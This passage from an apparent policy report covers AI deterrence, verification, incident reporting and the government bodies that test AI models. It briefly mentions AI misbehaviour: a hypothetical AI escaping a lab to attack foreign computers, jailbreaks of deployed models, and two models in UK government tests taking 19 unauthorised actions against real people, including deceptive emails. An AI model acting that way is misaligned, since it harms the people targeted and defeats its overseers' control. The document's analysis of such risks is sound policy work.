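Delay may be enough, however. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal argues that the gap between countries matters more than how advanced either one is. To illustrate with invented figures, if one country is six months ahead and each successful attack delays it by two months, three attacks would remove its lead, provided its rival kept working undisturbed. On this view, stealing the leader's model weights would also count as sabotage because it narrows the gap. *Against racing to AGI* (2025)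 likewise expects deterrence to slow AI development but considers a permanent stop implausible.

The proposal also conflicts with the efforts described earlier to protect models from theft and tampering. MAIM depends on each side being able to sabotage the other's projects, so Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI development in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But a developer can't easily leave its projects open to foreign saboteurs while keeping out criminals who want to steal the weights. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable.

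### Whether the conflict would stay limited

Even a government that could stop a project might not dare to. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

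A simple condition shows the dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project would soon give it dominance, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, *L* the harm from being dominated and *E* the expected harm from the conflict that the attack would cause. A government that compares only these things attacks when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *E*

Suppose an attack on a rival's AI project has a 60% chance of stopping it. If leaders consider domination by the rival 50 times as bad as the likely conflict, they would attack once they thought there was more than about a 3% chance that the project was dangerous. Intelligence agencies could easily make a mistake of that size. If leaders fear that the attack could lead to nuclear war, they might consider domination only twice as bad as the conflict. They would then need to be more than 83% certain that the project was dangerous, and they might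 never be. The threat could be too easy to trigger or too frightening to carry out, depending on how leaders judge harms that nobody has experienced.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry most about the first danger and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined government. A government that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses it anyway, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

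Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if the government continued, it would have to spend money and time defending its project, and its rivals would treat its refusal to negotiate as evidence of hostile intent. A rival could use small acts of sabotage to show that it was prepared to go further, which might persuade the government to stop, but the sabotage could also lead to retaliation. The escalation ladder works only if both sides interpret each step in the same way.

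### Resilience instead of sabotage

Much of the dispute depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields, with some of its military and economic benefits taking years to appear. In that case, no single moment would justify a preventive war. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improves its intelligence, keeps investing in AI and makes its society harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends building resilience, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress.

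Part of Mazarr's plan is to hide, disperse and defend the infrastructure on which AI depends. That would make an attack less tempting, but it would also make a country's projects harder for rivals to monitor. Rivals may be able to tolerate that uncertainty if progress is gradual, but secrecy could lead them to strike if an intelligence recursion could produce a decisive lead within months. Mazarr acknowledges that his argument would weaken if a single profound threshold appeared.

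*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats MAIM as an example of hype about how much military AI will change deterrence.

### What an agreement could verify

States could also agree to limit dangerous AI development and check each other's compliance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest methods such as inspections, cameras and location checks on chips. The table compares these with other possible sources of evidence.

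| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New large data centres, their cooling equipment and power lines | What the computers are doing; smaller or underground sites |
| Chip records and location checks | How many chips a country has declared and where they are | Smuggled or secretly manufactured chips; remote use |
| Electricity use | The approximate amount of computing at a site | Whether the site is training a model or running one for customers |
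| On-site inspections | Whether chips, logs and software match what the country declared | Sites that inspectors don't know about; falsified logs |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose of a project, including secret ones | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Chips are probably the best starting point for verification, because advanced AI needs many of them and few factories can make them. But even small gaps in the records could matter. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors failed to account for 1% of them, it could secretly use 10,000. Those could train the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights described earlier in about 26 days. They would have much less computing power than the country's other chips, so verification is more reliable for a rule against the very largest projects than for one against all dangerous projects.

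Monitoring electricity use has a similar limitation. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment, a million chips would use 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. That would be very hard to hide. The missing 10,000 would use only 15 megawatts, as a large factory might.

None of these measurements can reveal a better algorithm. A researcher can develop one on a few chips, and another country could then reach a dangerous capability with far less computing power than the agreement assumed. Inspectors also can't search a country for every copy of a model's weights, which fit on a few disks.

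Inspections may also expose military or commercial secrets, because inspectors must see enough to rule out a forbidden project. Hendrycks and Khoja favour AI-assisted inspections. In principle, an AI inspector could examine a data centre's records and report only whether it had found a violation, but both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a project is for, which can't be learned from chip counts and meters. Suppose a secret project employs 500 people and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If the government frightens its staff enough to cut each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of exposure falls to 22%. A whistleblower could be mistaken, or could be working for an intelligence service that wants to mislead a rival, so other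 governments would need to check the claim before acting on it.

Detecting a violation achieves little unless a response follows. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that a state could gain a tremendous advantage by secretly breaking an agreement, and proposes that states publicly agree to punish violators by more than they gained. If they expect to detect only half of all violations, for example, the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain. But a country that had already achieved dominance might be impossible to punish, so any agreement against superintelligence needs a way, possibly sabotage, to stop a violation before it succeeds.

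### Which development counts as malicious

Governments that build powerful AI usually see their own efforts as defensive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training AI as legitimate and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable, so governments' attitudes would have to change a great deal before MAIM could work.

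The United States and China also accuse each other of different things. According to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026), American officials object to distillation by Chinese companies, while China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators suggested the United States wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

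On 25 and 26 September 2026, the two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government's announcement called it AI. The White House uses its term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

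An incident channel could prevent some false alarms. For example, if an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, the United States could explain that it had not ordered the attack, though China would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Before a summit in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. At the summit on 19 November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not define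 it specifically.

Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Compliance would be difficult to verify even with inspectors, because the same weapon could wait for a person's approval during an inspection and act without it in a war.

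## What do developers and governments tell one another, and what must be reported?

An AI developer has records of an attacker's requests, the victim has traces of the break-in, and an intelligence service may know who the attacker is. They often need one another's information to understand an attack, but most sharing is voluntary. The law requires developers to report some incidents, but in the United States the reporting thresholds are so high that most known misuse falls below them.

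### Who knows what, and why they may keep quiet

| Information | Who usually has it | Who needs it | What discourages sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attacker, such as internet addresses or working habits | Developers, cloud companies, victims | Other developers, likely victims, police | Privacy law; fear of accusing an innocent customer |
| Flaws in a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks | The developer and whoever found the flaw | Developers whose models may have the same flaw | Risk of helping attackers; bad publicity; fear of government action |
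| Dangerous capabilities | The developer, often before release | Governments, software makers, other developers | Trade secrets; antitrust and export control law |
| Incidents that caused harm | Victims, and developers that can connect the harm to an account | Governments, organisations open to the same attack | Lawsuits; damage to reputation; duties of confidentiality |

Antitrust law affects what AI developers can tell one another because they are competitors. They can exchange an attacker's internet address without affecting competition, but if they discuss unreleased models they could also coordinate prices or release dates. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share. He also wanted the government to explain when it might have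 to publish information that companies give it voluntarily (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Sharing suspicions too early can harm innocent customers. If a developer passed on its first alerts without checking them, several companies could ban the same innocent person.

Developers also have to consider how a government might respond to bad news. After officials learned of the jailbreak in Fable 5, the public lost access to the model for 18 days. Other developers may have concluded that it is safer to tell governments little.

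Governments also have secrets that they can't always share with developers. An intelligence agency may know from an intercepted message that a developer's customer works for a foreign spy service, but be unable to warn the developer without revealing how it found out.

### Direct referrals and the Frontier Model Forum

The simplest way to share information is for one company's investigators to contact another's. OpenAI's tip about a repeat offender, for example, led Anthropic to the Kenyan propaganda operation described earlier. Such a referral is quick and specific, but it depends on knowing whom to contact. If *n* companies each keep a contact at every other company, they need

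*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

relationships. Six companies need 15, while thirty need 435. With a central body, each company needs only one.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in July 2023, fills this role for some of the largest developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI, which the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

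According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement allows members to share flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and information about people who try to break into models or manipulate them. Members can also share evidence of capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. For instance, a member that learns of a jailbreak can use the information to repair its own safeguards, but not to make its product more attractive to customers.

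The Forum chose a narrow scope to give the people who build safeguards information they could use, but that scope seems to leave out much ordinary crime. For example, a gang that uses a chatbot to write romance scams isn't trying to break into the model and doesn't need a dangerous capability, so developers would probably have to warn one another about the gang outside the agreement.

The agreement also leaves out every developer that isn't a member, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies behind many leading open-weight models. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to open further channels to governments where needed.

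### Channels to the US government

Many frontier developers already deal directly with the US government, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Meserole. CISA offers another route through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI, which it describes as a set of voluntary processes. The playbook covers how partners can report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply and what CISA does with the information.

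The playbook focuses on the security of AI systems themselves, so it is more useful to a company whose AI system has a vulnerability than to a developer that finds a customer using a secure model to steal from someone else.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a permanent hub, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Industries such as banking and healthcare already have such centres, where companies exchange warnings about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first such centre to cover a technology instead of a sector. AI companies could use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses.

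In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, called the plan for an AI information-sharing centre a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The centre appears not to have opened by early December 2026.

Andersen said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry would not later feel the need for a separate group. An industry group associated with Nvidia, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has since begun to build one. In August it announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed another body, an AI threat fusion centre. The government's Gold Eagle, described earlier, already handles reports of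 software flaws found with AI.

Meserole argues that improving existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. He runs one of the existing channels, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but duplication does cause problems. A small developer with two security staff can't take part in five groups, and a warning sent to one group may never reach the others.

Participants in a forum may also share little candid information if they fear legal trouble. The Department of Homeland Security has replaced a partnership it used for discussing threats with operators of critical infrastructure. The replacement lacks the liability protections that participants had valued most. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* cites the organization's security chief, Errol Weiss, as saying that companies had relied on those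 protections to speak openly about their weaknesses.

### The 2015 act and its short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main American law that protects such sharing. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with one another or with the federal government, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

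The act clearly covers the internet addresses that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used. It is less clear whether the act covers a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a toxin, because that threat is biological. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need. He still wants Congress to update the act, for example to include distillation attacks.

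The act's original term ended on 30 September 2025, and its protections lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. Congress has since renewed them only for short periods, through funding bills. The first renewal lasted until 30 January 2026, and a later one ran until 30 September 2026. A stopgap law approved on 2 September extended the protections again, to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

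A long-term renewal of the act has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, is blocking it. He wants an amendment that would prevent the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

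In November, about three dozen business groups urged Congress to renew the act for ten years and cited AI threats as a reason (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Banks and utilities were among the industries asking for this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

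Daniel had not seen much change in sharing since the original term ended, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, but it makes sense. Established members have already paid their lawyers and built their systems, while newcomers, including many AI developers, would be investing in an arrangement whose legal protection could end within weeks.

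Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that the government has much to offer in return. Daniel said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding.

On 12 November a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that the task force also discussed national standards for AI developers, which would cover incident reports. The task force did not adopt any rules.

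### What the law requires developers to report

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from reporting, which follows a particular event and goes to an authority. The table compares reporting duties in California, New York and the EU. California's duties are in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's are in the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines for companies that sign it.

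| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Largely as in California | Normally more than 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Harm that triggers a report | Mostly catastrophic harm, or death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of weights | Largely as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
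| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

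Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but no more than $1 million in California. California's fines apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

Under California's definition, misuse by a customer counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Harm from information that was already public in much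 the same form does not count.

The condition about human oversight could make developers less likely to report an attack to the authorities if the criminal supervised the AI agent closely. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Claude did most of the tactical work, but the attackers approved important steps. If a similar campaign caused $1 billion in damage, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report because the attackers' approval amounted to meaningful oversight.

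The EU's definition is broader because it covers incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to serious harm. A customer's crime can therefore count even if it hurts only one person, though the developer must have reason to connect the harm with its model.

### One attack under three laws

Suppose that in March 2027 a customer uses a frontier model to attack a hospital group with sites in California, New York and Germany. The customer approves each important step. The hospitals' computers fail for three days, a patient in Germany dies as a result, and the group loses $40 million. The developer finds the customer's conversations and connects them to the attack.

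One death and $40 million are far below California's catastrophic threshold. The customer also supervised the attack, nobody stole the weights and the model did not escape control. California law therefore does not require the developer to report the attack. New York's law probably would not either, because amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's.

In Europe, the death makes the attack a serious incident. If the developer has signed the code, it must send the AI Office a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. It must then send updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The code sets a two-day deadline for the first report if an incident causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These hospitals recovered in three days, so the shorter deadline probably does not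 apply.

The next table changes the facts.

| What happens | California | New York | European Union, under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack described above | No report | Probably no report | 10 days |
| The model attacks without meaningful supervision, kills one patient and causes $1.2 billion in damage | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| A thief copies the model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No report | Probably no report | 5 days |

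The most troubling gap in the American laws is in the reporting of stolen model weights, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. An early warning would give hospitals and software makers time to prepare, but SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only once it has led to death or injury, which might be months later.

SB 53 does not cover models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. California encourages developers to report incidents involving these models but does not require it. As developers learn to get more from the same computing power, dangerous models could increasingly fall below the threshold.

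### How much developers should have to report

Lower thresholds would give governments more information, but some would be of little use. If Anthropic had filed a report on each of the 832 accounts in its study of hacking, officials would have received 16 reports a week from one company. Many would have described a user who wrote malicious software and had no known victim. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions can make the important reports hard to find. Its members have an interest in narrow definitions because they would have to write the reports, but a small state office could easily be overwhelmed.

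A rule could avoid most of this by requiring reports only of confirmed break-ins and stolen weights. Such a rule would have covered the hacktivist who broke into at least 14 European organisations, but not a student whose malicious program never left their computer.

The Forum argues that short deadlines can also lead to premature and unreliable reports. Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign about two months after detecting it and still had to correct its description of the attack's speed the next day. A report written within 72 hours would probably contain more mistakes. But a hospital under attack cannot wait for a complete analysis, so it makes sense to require a brief warning first and allow corrections later. SB 53 partly does this by requiring only a short description in the first report and letting the developer amend it.

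The Forum also warns against rules that could give companies new reporting duties because they joined an information-sharing group. A company might keep a near miss to itself if telling a competitor meant it also had to tell a regulator.

California also gets some information before anything goes wrong. Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

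### Whether sharing and reporting help

There is little public evidence that sharing has stopped an attack. The Kenyan case shows that a referral can help a second company find an offender, but not how much harm this prevented. The Frontier Model Forum says that its members have shared collections of jailbreaks and used what they received to make "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither its February update nor its May brief gives an example of an attack this prevented. There may be a good reason, since a detailed example could reveal the flaw to other attackers, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' claims.

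An outside audit gives reason for caution about voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The companies earned, on average, just over half of the available points overall and 17% for protecting model weights. The researchers could not credit work that companies kept secret, so the scores may understate what companies did, particularly on security and confidential sharing.

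There is little public record of mandatory reports so far. SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from California's public records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027.

That report could contain very few incidents, or none. With thresholds as high as California's, a low number would be weak evidence of how much misuse occurred. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) supports SB 53 as a first step but wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

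## Which public bodies are responsible, and what powers do they have?

To stop people from misusing a new model, a government needs to know what the model can do and have the authority to act on that knowledge. In the United States and Britain, the bodies that test models depend mostly on developers' cooperation. The European Union and China have regulators that can order a developer to restrict a model, although China's compulsory tests mainly concern what chatbots say.

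### Executive Order 14409

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, described earlier, deals with criminals, while Section 3 sets up a voluntary system for testing AI models before release. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold score. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model reaches the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

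The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners may get the model well before the public does. The developer and the government can also choose the partners together.

A developer can refuse all of this. The order states that section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that sentence does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5.

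Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned about stifling innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was a cut in government access from 90 days to 30. The firm questions whether officials might use the review to win concessions from developers. Because the threshold is classified, officials could also change how many models they review without telling the public.

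The test covers only hacking. A model that gave expert help with a dangerous biological virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not become a covered frontier model.

### What each American agency does

| Body | Main tasks | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the test; its director decides which models are covered | None under the order |
| Treasury | Helps design the test and the voluntary framework; set up Gold Eagle, which sorts reports of software flaws | None under the order |
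| CISA | Helps design the test and the framework; protects civilian federal networks; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | None under the order, though it can tell civilian federal agencies to secure their systems |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models for hacking, biological and chemical risks | None; it works by agreement |

The order does not name CAISI, but it requires the other agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI to play a meaningful role because it has much of the government's technical expertise. CAISI had agreements with developers before the order. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward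 safety* (2026).

The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency also has a centre that helps protect the AI used in national security systems and by defence contractors. The centre finds and counters vulnerabilities, develops good practices and works with industry, according to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

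CAISI had already tested Fable 5's safeguards, so *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) seems to go too far in calling the NSA the only federal agency capable of attacking the best models to find their weaknesses. The NSA does know far more than CAISI about foreign hackers and codebreaking, which is useful for judging whether a model would help a hostile state.

The NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists objects that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres depend on the government for money, not on AI developers, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from a company than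 from the Defense Department. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

CISA has the largest job outside the testing programme, but its staff fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 a year later. The order gave CISA 30 days to issue instructions for protecting federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. It provided no new money for this work. It told the government's personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, but new recruits take time to replace experienced staff.

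### The framework the government would not publish

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff from leading AI companies reviewed it at the White House the next day.

The White House had not published its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The White House still had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

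Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous sources. Sources told Axios that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). A person familiar with the briefing said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

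Nolan also reports that officials want to review models that are as close to finished as possible. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it. These restrictions would make theft less likely and reduce the risk from models that companies use internally before release. But a developer that relies on its newest model for research could lose much of that use for a month, which is a strong reason not to volunteer.

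*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that it exempts open-weight models. One justification is that these models are less capable than the best closed ones. However, testing before release is especially valuable for open models, because their developers cannot recall them.

The exemption may not help the companies it covers. Some developers of open models told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

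### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day he told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that the companies agreed to set up:

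1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including hacking, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

If a manager hid a failed test, the outside auditor could discover it and tell the board, but that board is part of the company that wants to sell the model. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

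Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its co-leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

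The White House AI task force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society and operators of critical infrastructure. Working with those operators is one of the main jobs of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign of CISA in the task force.

A presidential announcement cannot give a task force new legal powers, but its members can still use the powers they already have. The FTC can take action against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer falsely advertised that outside auditors had approved its controls, the FTC might be able to act, even though the accord is voluntary.

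The government may also be using more influence than it admits. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei does not name the models, the sources or the legal power the government used. If the report is right, developers have less freedom to refuse than they appear to have under the June order.

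### Britain

Britain gives the study of AI models and the defence of computer networks to different public bodies. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and researches safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on security and helps them respond to serious attacks.

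In the Zero Energy experiment described earlier, the institute ran the test and the NCSC explained what the results meant for real organisations. The two bodies need each other's work, since a hospital cannot tell from a test score which computer to repair first.

Neither body can order a developer to submit a model or delay its release. The institute relies on agreements with developers, which have given it early access to some leading models. It can publish a worrying result or warn ministers, but the developer decides how to respond.

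Other British regulators have powers over some uses of AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots. The act was written to deal with harmful content, so it would be poorly suited to stopping the release of a model that is good at hacking.

Government testing can cause harm. Nolan reports that during the institute's tests in July 2026, two AI models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring. A law that required more testing would need to specify who is responsible when a test goes wrong.

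### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by imitating attackers, and to reduce serious risks. Developers run these tests themselves and do not need a government licence to release a model. The duties also apply to open-weight models that are powerful enough, which the reported American framework does not cover.

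The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model through the developer's service, or access to the source code. A scientific panel can also alert the office if it believes a model poses a serious risk.

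If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the law, reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The law calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one can face the fines described earlier.

The Commission gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall order would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

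During a cyberattack, each member state's cyber agency leads the response in its country. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides expertise and support. When a large attack affects several countries, the EU-CyCLONe network brings the national agencies together. If criminals used one AI model against hospitals in France and Poland, French and Polish agencies would help the hospitals, while the AI Office would deal with the model's developer. The office would need information from the national agencies to know which model was involved.

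### China

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, as most general chatbots could.

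Officials can inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can order the company to suspend the service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. If users break the law, companies must report them to the authorities and act against them, for example by limiting or closing their accounts.

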